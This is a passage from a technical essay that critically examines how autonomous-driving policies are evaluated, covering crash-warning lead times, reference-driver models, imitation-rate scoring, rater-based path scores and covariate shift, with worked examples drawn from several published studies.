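Assume that a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, that the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the flag, and that they slow the car by 7 m/s². With speed $v$, delay $t_d$ and deceleration $a$, the car needs this distance to stop:

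$$v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 39 \text{ m}$$

If the flag comes one second before impact, the obstacle is 20 metres away. The car covers ten of those metres at full speed and brakes over the other ten, so it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 10} \approx 16$ m/s. A tester who requires one second of lead time would still record a correct detection.

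| Flag before impact | Distance left | Impact speed | Energy left at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 20 m/s | 100% |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 16 m/s | 65% |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 11 m/s | 30% |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | none | none |

The late flags still make crashes less severe, a benefit that a count of crashes doesn't measure. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so slowing down after a flag at 1.5 seconds removes 70% of the energy, even though the car still crashes.

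The lead time needed for a full stop is $t_d + v/2a$, or 1.9 seconds here. It falls to 1.2 seconds at 10 m/s and rises to 3 seconds at 20 m/s on a slippery road where braking is limited to 4 m/s², so no single minimum lead time suits all three cases. The dashcam models in the previous section predicted only about a fifth of crashes 1.5 seconds ahead, even at a generous 10% false-alarm rate. Some of those crashes could have been avoided with just a swerve or a little braking, but a full stop from 20 m/s takes more than 1.5 seconds of warning.

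### Lead times and crashes avoided in iPrism

Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism* (2024), measured both lead time and crashes avoided. Their risk score is the share of the ego vehicle's escape routes that other vehicles block. If $|T|$ is the volume of states the ego vehicle can safely reach over the next few seconds, and $|T_\varnothing|$ is the volume it could reach with no other vehicles present:

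$$\text{risk} = \frac{|T_\varnothing| - |T|}{|T_\varnothing|}$$

The score is 0 when nobody is in the way and 1 when no escape route remains. Unlike time-to-collision, it rises when a car alongside blocks a lane.

Cui and colleagues ran a learned driving policy through simulated scenarios based on common American crash types. They defined lead time as the unbroken stretch of non-zero risk before a crash. Their risk score gave an average lead time of 3.69 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for time-to-collision. They also trained a controller that could override the policy by braking, or by accelerating when a car approached from behind, and compared it with an automatic braking rule based on time-to-collision.

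| Scenario | Lead time, escape routes | Lead time, time-to-collision | Crashes, policy alone | Avoided by controller | Avoided by braking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from behind cuts in | 2.94 s | 0.00 s | 519 | 252 (49%) | 0 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 8.37 s | 0.00 s | 170 | 167 (98%) | 0 |
| Car ahead slows down | 2.22 s | 3.30 s | 118 | 103 (87%) | 108 (92%) |
| Car behind runs into ego vehicle | 1.23 s | 0.02 s | 770 | 282 (37%) | no figure |

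Earlier warnings did not always prevent more crashes. The escape-route score gave more warning when a car cut in from behind than when the car ahead slowed down, yet the controller avoided only 49% of the cut-in crashes, compared with 87% of the slowdown crashes. When the car ahead slowed down, time-to-collision gave an earlier warning than the escape-route score, and the simple braking rule did slightly better than the controller.

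The lead times are optimistic because Cui and colleagues calculated them from the other vehicles' true future paths, which a car can't know while driving, and counted any risk above zero as a warning. In Argoverse, a dataset of ordinary driving, the median risk score for all surrounding vehicles together is 0.09, so an alarm triggered by any risk above zero would be on at least half the time. Such frequent alarms can inflate the lead times, as they can mean time-to-accident.

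The controller doesn't receive the risk score during a drive either. It works from camera images, and the score is used only in training, as part of the reward. The evidence that the score helps therefore comes from a comparison with a controller trained without it, which avoided 1% of crashes when a car cut in from behind, 2% when a car ahead cut in and 86% when a car ahead slowed. So the score made a large difference for cut-ins and almost none for a slowing car. The headline figure of 67.8% of crashes avoided is the average of the four percentages in the table, but of all 1,577 crashes, the controller avoided 804, or 51%.

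### When braking creates a hazard

The controller did worst when a car approached from behind. Braking often makes that situation more dangerous because the car behind closes in faster. Cui and colleagues add that in many of these cases the other car was going so fast that even full acceleration could not have prevented the crash. An earlier warning helps in such a case only if another action, such as changing lanes, is still possible.

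Needless braking can cause the same kind of crash on a clear road. Suppose the car in the braking example makes an emergency stop for an obstacle that isn't there. Assume that another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and that its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at a closing speed of about 10 m/s. At the rates worked out earlier, there are about 130 false alarms for every correct flag, so a car that made an emergency stop at each one would be dangerous in traffic. A gentler response, such as easing off the accelerator, makes false alarms less harmful but leaves less distance for braking when the obstacle is real.

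### Better warnings, similar crash rates

Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, tested how much the quality of the warnings affects the result. Every half-second, their software chooses whether to keep going, speed up, slow down, or change lanes to the left or right. A predictor first estimates how the surrounding vehicles would move over the next two seconds under each option. Ordinary code then flags an option as dangerous if it would lead to a collision or bring time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. Jev, a model that selects from fixed answers, picks an option and is instructed to avoid the dangerous ones whenever a safe one exists. Because the flags apply to possible actions, the detection rate here is the share of dangerous actions that are flagged using the predictor's estimates.

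Qu and colleagues compared a learned predictor with a simple one that predicts surrounding traffic will keep its speed and heading. They also ran Jev with a text description of the scene but no predictions. One set of driving tests used a simulated motorway merge. The other replayed traffic recorded on two Californian freeways, but the drivers in it reacted if the ego vehicle got in their way.

| Traffic and predictor | Dangerous actions flagged | False alarms | Runs with a collision |
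|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, none | – | – | 26.0% |
| Simulated, constant velocity | 89.1% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Simulated, learned | 94.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Replayed, none | – | – | 48.2% |
| Replayed, constant velocity | 92.3% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| Replayed, learned | 92.7% | 10.0% | 2.8% |

Nearly all of the drop in collisions came from having a predictor at all, whether learned or simple. In replayed traffic, the learned predictor was clearly better at warning. At the same 10% false-alarm rate, the simple one would have flagged only 85% of dangerous actions. But the car crashed in 14 of 500 runs with the learned predictor and in 9 with the simple one. In ten runs it crashed only with the learned predictor, and in five only with the simple one. That split could easily be chance, so the test shows no clear difference in safety. One possible reason is that the detection rate counts close calls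 and collisions alike. Of the actions that ended in a collision, the simple predictor flagged 95% and the learned one 91%.

The more accurate warnings did help the car stop when a passenger asked. The simple predictor assumes that the car behind will not brake, so after a stop request in replayed traffic it marked slowing down as dangerous in 69% of decisions, compared with 37% for the learned predictor. Its false alarms delayed braking, so the car took 3.4 seconds to stop rather than the 1.8 seconds it took with the learned one.

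In eight of the learned predictor's 12 collisions in the simulated merge, a car was trapped near the end of the ramp, and the predictor had flagged every option as dangerous for several steps. More accurate flags at that point would not have prevented these collisions, because the car needed to act before it ran out of safe options. Only one collision happened after Jev picked a flagged option when a safe one existed.

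The simulation also waits for each decision, so its collision rates don't reflect how long the software takes to decide. When Qu and colleagues replaced Jev with GPT-6-luna, a general-purpose reasoning model, the collision rate in the merge fell to 0.6%, but each decision took 2.2 seconds. At 20 m/s a car travels 44 metres in that time, more than the stopping distance in the braking example. Jev takes about 0.25 seconds per decision, during which the car travels 5 metres. Both versions also received exact positions and speeds instead of sensor estimates.

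### Scoring a stop command as an avoided crash

*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for driving policies built on models that process both images and text. The safeguard checks each proposed action against a set of rules, taking into account how nearby road users moved over the last few steps. If the action breaks a rule, the safeguard sends the model a written reminder and prompts it again.

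In their best-known test, an experienced driver operated a real vehicle connected to a simulator, in which a pedestrian suddenly ran into the lane. Zhang and colleagues then fed the recordings to DriveLM, a driving model, with and without the safeguard. They report these collision rates over 20 trials each:

| Driver | Collisions | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7 of 20 | 35% | 15–59% |
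| DriveLM | 13 of 20 | 65% | 41–85% |
| DriveLM with GuardAD | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |

The intervals overlap heavily. If the safeguard had no effect, two independent sets of 20 trials would differ by five or more collisions about 15% of the time. The two versions of the model received the same recordings, so a trial-by-trial comparison might be more conclusive, but Zhang and colleagues report only the totals.

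The scoring is a bigger problem than the sample size. Only the human's collisions came from driving. Zhang and colleagues counted a collision for the model if neither the model nor the safeguard issued a stop command in the 2.5 seconds before the marked time of impact. A command issued one second before impact would count as an avoided crash, even though a car travelling at 20 m/s would still hit the pedestrian at about 16 m/s. The model with the safeguard also takes 1.77 seconds on average to produce an answer on a powerful server. The test therefore measures whether a stop command appeared, so its result is closer to a detection rate than to a collision rate.

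The safeguard did control a car in a separate closed-loop test in CARLA, where it raised the share of routes completed successfully from 8.5% to 12.3%. Zhang and colleagues present this as a 46% improvement, which is the relative increase, but the car still failed on nearly nine in ten routes.

Another test replaced the written reminder with a forced stop or slowdown. On a set of accident videos, the accident rate was 64% without a safeguard, 36% with reminders and 29% with forced braking. However, forced braking lowered the task performance score from 42 to 38, while reminders raised it to 52. All of these figures come from GPT-4o's grading of the model's answers, so they suggest a trade-off between caution and useful driving but don't measure it on a road.

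### Would an attentive driver have avoided it?

Some crashes leave the ego vehicle no safe action, and it makes little sense to penalise a policy for those. Yan and colleagues' label records whether any possible manoeuvre could have prevented the collision. Reference-driver models set a lower standard, under which a policy only has to avoid crashes that an attentive human would have prevented. The tester puts a simulated driver with human reaction times and braking into the same situation and checks whether it crashes.

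The robotaxi company Waymo published an early example in 2022 called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that NIEON's reaction time is measured from when another road user does something surprising, and is shorter when the situation develops faster. A fixed reaction time tends to be too long for sudden dangers and too short for gradual ones.

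Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied NIEON to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They put Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. There were 36 such crashes, excluding three in which another vehicle struck the Waymo vehicle from behind. Waymo's software avoided 20 of them without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early, and the other 16 required hard braking or swerving.

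Of those 16, Waymo's software avoided 12 and NIEON avoided 10. Serious-injury risk fell by 93% with Waymo's software and 84% with NIEON, so both also reduced the severity of the crashes they could not avoid. In three of its six crashes, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before impact. The two systems differ by only two crashes, and all of the researchers worked for Waymo. NIEON also takes over only once the conflict has begun, at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers emergency reactions and leaves out the early slowing that prevented more than half of the 36 crashes.

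Regulators use such models too. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models from the regulation's 2023 version on 38 near-crashes in the United States. In each one, another car cut in sharply and the human driver braked in time. Olleja and colleagues removed the human's braking from each reconstruction and let each model respond instead. If the driver had not responded, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a crash.

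The first model, CCDM, begins a fixed 1.15-second delay when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. After the delay, it brakes only if time-to-collision is under two seconds. Its median response came half a second later than the human's, and it crashed three times, each time because the other car moved sideways quickly. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger. It never crashed, but its median response came 0.7 seconds before the human's, and in one case it braked for a car two lanes away.

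So whether a crash counts as preventable can depend on which model the tester picks. The three cut-ins that CCDM failed to avoid would count as unpreventable under one model in the regulation and preventable under the other. Testers who use a lenient model will class crashes that real drivers avoid as unpreventable, while an overcautious model can lead them to fault a system for crashes that no careful human would have prevented.

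Olleja and colleagues reply that researchers can test the models against human behaviour and reject the ones that fail. At a minimum, a reference driver should not crash where competent humans don't. They recommend testing on near-crashes as well as crashes, and adding a measure of urgency such as the other car's sideways speed. They also suggest considering the NIEON approach.

This is a good answer to the problem with CCDM. The collection of near-crashes leaves out drivers who failed, but only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so this omission probably doesn't explain CCDM's three crashes in 38. Near-crashes are less useful for judging whether a model is too cautious, because a human avoided every one of them. Judging that requires crashes that attentive drivers failed to prevent.

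A regulator who chooses how good the reference driver should be is deciding how much safety to require, and better data still won't determine that choice. Scanlon and colleagues place the average driver, NIEON and the physical limits of any driver on one scale, and they say their study doesn't set a target for automated systems.

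## When an action counts as a copy of the expert's

Imitation rate also compares a policy with a reference driver, but the reference is what one driver did at one recorded moment. Testers have to choose how closely the policy's action must match the recorded one and how much weight to give each moment. The log doesn't determine either choice, and a match doesn't show that the action was safe.

### Manoeuvres, tolerances and distances

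The coarsest method sorts manoeuvres into classes, such as braking or turning left, and counts a match when the policy's action and the expert's fall into the same class. The classes can also be very fine. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that picks its next four seconds of driving from 8,192 ready-made paths, obtained by clustering recordings of human drivers. A tester could count a match only when the policy picks the path nearest to the expert's, but with so many paths, picking an almost identical one would count as a miss.

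Another method compares the controls themselves. If the expert steers at angle $\delta_i$ and accelerates at $a_i$, the policy's $\hat\delta_i$ and $\hat a_i$ match when both fall within a tolerance:

$$|\hat\delta_i - \delta_i| \le \varepsilon_\delta \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat a_i - a_i| \le \varepsilon_a$$

Displacement error compares whole paths. If $p_t$ is the expert's position at step $t$ and $\hat p_t$ is the position the policy planned for that step, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) over $T$ steps are:

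$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert$$

A policy's path tends to drift away from the expert's over time, so a limit in metres is usually stricter when applied to the final error than to the average. For instance, one model in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) has an average error of 0.58 over four seconds and a final error of 1.69.

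These methods can disagree about a single moment. Assume that the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when the car ahead slows down, and that the expert brakes steadily at 3 m/s² for the next four seconds. Three policies plan different responses, with positions compared every half-second:

| Policy's plan | Same manoeuvre now? | Braking within 0.5 m/s² now? | Average displacement | Final displacement |
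|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² throughout | Yes | No | 3.2 m | 8.0 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² for one second, then hold speed | Yes | Yes | 4.3 m | 13.5 m |
| Coast for half a second, then brake at 4 m/s² | No | No | 0.9 m | 0.5 m |

Only the second plan passes the braking test, and only the third would pass a two-metre limit on average displacement. The second plan matches the expert's action exactly at the moment of the test, but it would end 13.5 metres further forward than the expert, possibly hitting the car ahead. A policy usually replans several times a second, so it may brake again and avoid this. The third plan follows the expert's path closely but brakes late and hard. Yang and colleagues warn that two paths can have similar displacement errors even when one is smooth and the other brakes hard needlessly.

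### How a 99% score can be worse than 95%

Suppose a test has 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are critical, meaning that the wrong action causes a crash. Policy A agrees with the expert on every routine decision but gets every critical one wrong, so its imitation rate is 99%. Policy B gets every critical decision right but differs harmlessly from the expert on 500 routine ones, for example by changing lanes a second later, so its imitation rate is 95%. Policy A therefore ranks higher on imitation rate, even though it is the only one that crashes.

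A tester can correct this by giving critical decisions more weight. If $m_i$ is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and $w_i$ is the weight of decision $i$:

$$\text{weighted imitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With a weight of 1 for routine decisions, the result depends on the weight for critical ones:

| Weight of a critical decision | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
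| 5 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| 99 | 50.0% | 97.5% |

The ranking flips at a weight of 5. At 99, the critical decisions together count as much as all the routine ones.

Real driving probably needs far larger weights. Xu, Lin and colleagues (*WOD-E2E*, 2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and challenging situations. Their automatic filter kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. If 3 decisions in 10,000 were critical, a policy that failed only those three would score 99.97%. A policy that got them right but differed harmlessly on 500 others would score higher only if critical decisions had a weight above 167.

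The weight sets how many harmless differences count as much as one crash, which no measurement can determine. A developer who chooses the weight after seeing the results can make either policy rank first. Some benchmarks, such as NAVSIM, build in a severe penalty for crashes. NAVSIM scores planned paths against real recordings and multiplies the rest of a plan's score by a factor for at-fault collisions, so one such collision can reduce the score to zero.

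Reporting agreement separately for routine and critical decisions avoids having to choose a weight. Policy A would then score 100% and 0%, and policy B about 95% and 100%, making A's failure on critical decisions obvious. *Imitation Is Not Enough* similarly groups its test scenarios by collision risk. Someone still has to label the critical moments, which raises the same difficulties as labelling accident-prone situations.

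### When several actions would have been safe

In the example, policy B's 500 differences were harmless by assumption. A log contains only what the driver did, so we can't use it to tell harmless differences from dangerous ones. If a van blocks half the lane, a careful driver may wait behind it or go round it. If the recorded driver went round, a policy that waits will fail the test.

This limits how high the imitation rate can go. Suppose that at such moments 60% of careful drivers choose one safe action and 40% choose another, and nothing in the scene predicts which one a driver will choose. A policy could match at most 60% of them, by always choosing the more common action. A careful driver picked at random would match another only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$).

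Xu and colleagues tried to solve this by having people rate several paths for each situation. Their dataset contains 4,021 recordings of hard cases, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. For each rated case, an existing prediction model generated up to 64 paths, and software reduced these to a dozen or fewer. Trained raters then picked three, including at least one they considered appropriate, and scored each from 0 to 10.

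The Rater Feedback Score compares a policy's plan with all three paths, three and five seconds ahead. Around each path there is a zone of tolerance. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, it extends 1 metre to either side and 4 metres ahead and behind at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. It shrinks to half that size at very low speeds. If $s$ is the raters' score for a path, and $r$ is the larger of the plan's sideways and lengthwise errors, each divided by its tolerance, the plan earns:

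$$s \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\;0)}$$

A plan inside the zone gets the path's full score. A plan 20% outside it gets 63% of that score, and a plan 50% outside gets 32%. The plan's final score is its best result among the three paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

Across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between displacement error and the Rater Feedback Score. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors (2.8) but a much lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had a higher error than many submissions and a rater score near the top. So a tester who accepts several good paths will sometimes choose a different model than a tester who accepts only the recorded path.

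The new score has weaknesses of its own:

- The minimum of 4 hides how bad a failure is. A plan that turns right when every rated path turns left gets 4. The best of the models that Xu and colleagues describe, Poutine, averages 7.99, which is also what a model would get if it matched a perfect path in two-thirds of cases and failed completely in the other third.
- The zones are large. At five seconds, a plan can stop seven metres beyond the best path and keep the full score, even if a pedestrian is standing there. The plan above that coasted and then braked hard would also get full marks if the raters had given the expert's path a 10.
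- Raters deduct 2 points for a violation of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. Read literally, a path with a single safety violation keeps 8 points, more than the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.
- A safe fourth option gets no credit unless it lies near one of the three paths. Raters also judged every path against what other road users went on to do in the recording, although a different manoeuvre might have changed their behaviour.

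To validate the score, Xu and colleagues changed a model in ways they expected to help in rare situations, such as adding cameras, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This shows that the score moves in the expected direction, but not how it relates to crashes. They say they used an open-loop test because realistic simulation of camera images costs too much.

### When the expert is wrong or sees more

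In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) programmed two "expert" drivers for most of their tests, a timid one that slows at the slightest risk and an aggressive one that drives fast and often collides. The aggressive driver is a deliberately extreme example of a bad expert, and a policy with a 100% imitation rate against it would reproduce its collisions.

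Ordinary logs contain few crashes, but they include late braking and other poor choices that happened to end well. Waymo's logs also mix manual driving with driving by its own software, so a policy that matches them may be copying that software rather than a human driver.

Even a good expert can be a bad standard for a policy that has less information. *IGDrivSim* tests this by restricting what a simulated car can observe while training it on recordings of human drivers, who could see more. Policies trained only by copying struggled to learn good behaviour. The same gap distorts the imitation rate. If a driver brakes for a cyclist whom the policy's cameras can't see, the policy could match the driver only by braking for no visible reason.

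### Halfway between two safe paths

Suppose a tyre lies in the middle of a lane. Half the drivers in the logs pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half pass it 1.5 metres to the right. The table compares a policy that always passes on the left with one that drives straight over the tyre:

| Measure | Always left | Over the tyre |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 4.5 m² | 2.25 m² |
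| Mean distance (lower is better) | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Imitation rate, tolerance 0.5 m | 50% | 0% |
| Imitation rate, tolerance 1.5 m | 50% | 100% |

Squared error is lowest at the average of the two safe paths, so training on squared error favours the policy that hits the tyre. Mean distance doesn't distinguish between the two policies. An imitation rate with a narrow tolerance identifies the better policy, but with a tolerance of 1.5 metres, the policy that hits the tyre counts as matching every driver in the log.

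Xu and colleagues show a real plan of this kind. In one scene, the rated paths either stay in the lane or change lanes. The model's plan runs between them at high speed and receives the minimum score.

Policies can average speeds as well as positions. When Cao and colleagues trained one policy on both the timid and the aggressive driver, it became mildly timid or mildly aggressive and didn't learn when to drive each way. A policy that chooses from a fixed set of paths, like the one in *DriveDPO*, is less likely to blend two manoeuvres because it selects only one path, though it can still choose the wrong one.

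### Equal distance, different outcome

Distance from the expert does not account for direction. Suppose the expert stops 1.5 metres behind a lorry. A plan that stops two metres earlier has a final displacement error of two metres, and so does a plan that continues two metres further and hits the lorry. Shang and colleagues make the same point about emergency braking, and add that when overtaking, even a small sideways difference can take the car out of its lane and into a collision.

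Cao and colleagues had examined how policies behave in what they call near-accident driving, where a small change in the scene can require a completely different action. If an oncoming car is slowing down, the ego vehicle can turn left across its path; if the oncoming car is slightly faster, the ego vehicle must stop. Networks that learn by imitation tend to change their output only slightly when the scene changes slightly, so they can produce an action halfway between going and stopping, which leaves the ego vehicle in the junction.

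Their method, H-REIL, trains one imitation policy on each of the two drivers. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), decides every few moments which of the two imitation policies should drive. It receives a penalty for time taken and a very large penalty for a collision. The tests covered five scenarios, including a hidden car at a junction and a car ahead that stops abruptly. Each policy ran 100 times in each scenario. The other car drove dangerously in about half of the runs, and only those runs count toward the collision rate.

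In CARLA, the more realistic of two simulators, H-REIL had a lower collision rate than the policy trained on both drivers together. It collided about as often as the timid policy but finished sooner. In the simpler simulator, it drove faster than the combined policy and had a similar number of accidents. Forty-nine people who rated recordings of a merging manoeuvre also preferred it, although their ratings measure how good the driving looks to an observer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because only H-REIL learned from a collision penalty. The combined policy in CARLA also learned from just 100 demonstrations of each driving style, and Cao and colleagues blame inadequate demonstrations for some of its failures.

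*DriveDPO* applies safety information to every path on its menu. Shang and colleagues first run each path in NAVSIM's simulator, where other road users repeat their recorded movements, and compute its PDM Score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time-to-collision and C for comfort. The policy then learns to give each path a probability that depends on this score and on the path's distance $d$ from the human's. With the weights that Shang and colleagues chose, their formula simplifies to:

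$$\text{target probability} \propto \text{PDMS} \times e^{-0.1\,d}$$

Each extra unit of distance lowers the target by about 10%, but a PDM Score of zero rules out a path however close it is to the human's. A second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The policy samples 1,024 paths for each scene. The preferred path is the one with the highest target, and the rejected path is the one closest to the human's among those with a PDM Score below 0.3. Training on these pairs teaches the policy to avoid unsafe paths that closely resemble the human's.

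NAVSIM's test set has about 12,000 samples. These are the results for four ways of training the policy:

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time-to-collision | Progress | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

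The policy trained only on human paths did worst overall, mainly because it left the drivable area more often and made less progress. But it did better on collisions than the policy trained only on rules. Human driving evidently contains safety information that NAVSIM's rules miss, so the table supports combining the two signals rather than abandoning imitation.

The choice of rejected path also mattered a little. The PDM Score was 90.0 when the rejected path was the unsafe one nearest to the human's, and 89.3 when it was the lowest-scoring one. All these gains are on the score that the policy was trained to raise. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes, the full policy completed 30.6% successfully. An earlier model, TCP, completed 30.0%, a difference of fewer than two routes. Shang and colleagues report no Bench2Drive result for the version trained only on human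 paths, so we can't tell from this test how much the safety training helped.

Researchers call an unsafe path close to the expert's a hard negative. *DA-WAM* (2026) defines it with two thresholds, a maximum distance from the expert and a minimum loss of safety:

$$d(\tau^-, \tau^{\text{expert}}) < \epsilon_{\text{geo}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_{\text{safety}}(\tau^-, \tau^{\text{expert}}) > \epsilon_{\text{safety}}$$

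If the first threshold is no larger than the tester's limit on displacement, every such path $\tau^-$ counts as a successful copy.

Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that two paths can have nearly identical imitation losses even though one is recoverable and the other ends in a collision. Their method, BeyondDrive, uses a generative model to produce hard negatives, which are unsafe paths near the expert's, and a sampling rule to vary how those paths fail. The training loss pulls the policy's plan toward the expert's path and pushes it away from the unsafe ones. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) also trains on near-expert paths that fail a safety check.

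BeyondDrive raises the PDM Score of Latent TransFuser, a camera-based imitation model, to 89.7. Shang and colleagues list the model at 83.8 without BeyondDrive. The gain of about six points is approximate because the figures come from different papers, but it is similar to the gain in *DriveDPO*. Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, without further training. Wizwand, a benchmark-tracking site, lists the policy's route coverage there as 76.8 on easy scenarios and 29.6 on extreme ones.

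Two versions of a more recent model in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), which learns from scored alternatives to the recorded path, score 95.1 and 95.6 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. No model could outscore the humans on an imitation measure, because it gives the expert's own path the highest possible score. The higher NAVSIM scores don't mean that the models are safer than people. In Shang and colleagues' figures, the human drivers have perfect scores for collisions, drivable area and time-to-collision, and lose points almost entirely on progress, so a model can beat them only by getting further along the route.

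### Driving like people in general

A policy can act differently from the driver in the log and still drive as people normally do. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, introduced a public contest that measures resemblance to human behaviour in general. The contest evaluates models of the other road users in a simulator, which have to react believably to the ego vehicle's actions. Montali and colleagues define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour.

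Each model receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users (*BehaviorGPT*, 2024). For each feature, the evaluator builds a distribution from the 32 runs and computes how probable the recorded value is under it (*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) groups the features into motion (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (such as time-to-collision), and position on the road. Collisions count for more than other features because they are safety-critical failures (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026).

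The tyre in the lane shows how the contest's metric differs from an imitation rate. Suppose human drivers pass the tyre on the left and right equally often. One model does the same, while a second goes left 99% of the time. Each run of either model has a 50% chance of matching the recorded driver, so they tie on imitation rate. The contest measures surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what the driver did. Average surprise is 0.69 for the first model and 2.3 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better because it reproduces the variety among human drivers. A model that always drove over the tyre would do worse than both.

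*BehaviorGPT* also reports a minimum average displacement error, which uses only the run closest to the recording. A model could score well on it with one accurate run and 31 bad ones.

Realism doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than policies trained by self-play. In self-play, simulated drivers learn by driving among copies of themselves. Policies trained by self-play alone scored 0.68 for realism, and those trained with an added term that keeps them closer to human behaviour scored 0.725.

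A simulator needs other drivers who sometimes cut in or brake late, because traffic made up only of careful drivers isn't a hard test. There is no reason for the policy under test to copy those habits, but a realism score would reward it for cutting in and braking late as often as people do.

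## How a policy that copies well can still drive badly

Imitation rate covers only situations from the expert's own drives. When the policy drives, a small steering error moves the car off the expert's line. The next camera image then looks slightly different from any in the expert's drives, and the policy may respond with a larger error. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters.

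*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of compounding errors back to the time of ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) reports that the developers of PilotNet, a later steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA, added artificially shifted and rotated camera views to the training data to teach the network how to recover from errors.

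### One departure in a thousand decisions

Assume that a policy makes ten decisions a second and has a 0.1% chance of departing from the expert's action at each one, independently of the others. Its imitation rate is 99.9%. A minute of driving contains 600 decisions, so the chance of at least one departure is:

$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 45\%$$

Real errors cluster in difficult places, so they aren't independent. In a small policy that Kieto trained in CARLA, error stayed about twice as high on right turns as on straight roads throughout training. Clustering makes a minute without any departure more likely, but it also makes several departures in a row at a junction more likely.

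A departure from the expert's line matters more if the policy can't recover. The table compares two policies with an imitation rate of 99.9%. One never returns to the expert's line after a departure, while the other always returns within a second, so each of its departures affects about ten decisions.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Chance of a departure | Decisions off the line, no recovery | Decisions off the line, quick recovery |
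|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 45% | 149 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 99.8% | 5,003 | 60 |

When the drive lengthens from ten seconds to a minute, the time off the line grows about thirtyfold for the first policy and sixfold for the second. The imitation rate can't distinguish them, because an expert log rarely contains the situations where they differ. A good driver seldom drifts towards the kerb, so the log has few examples of how to steer away from it.

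### Ross and Bagnell's bound

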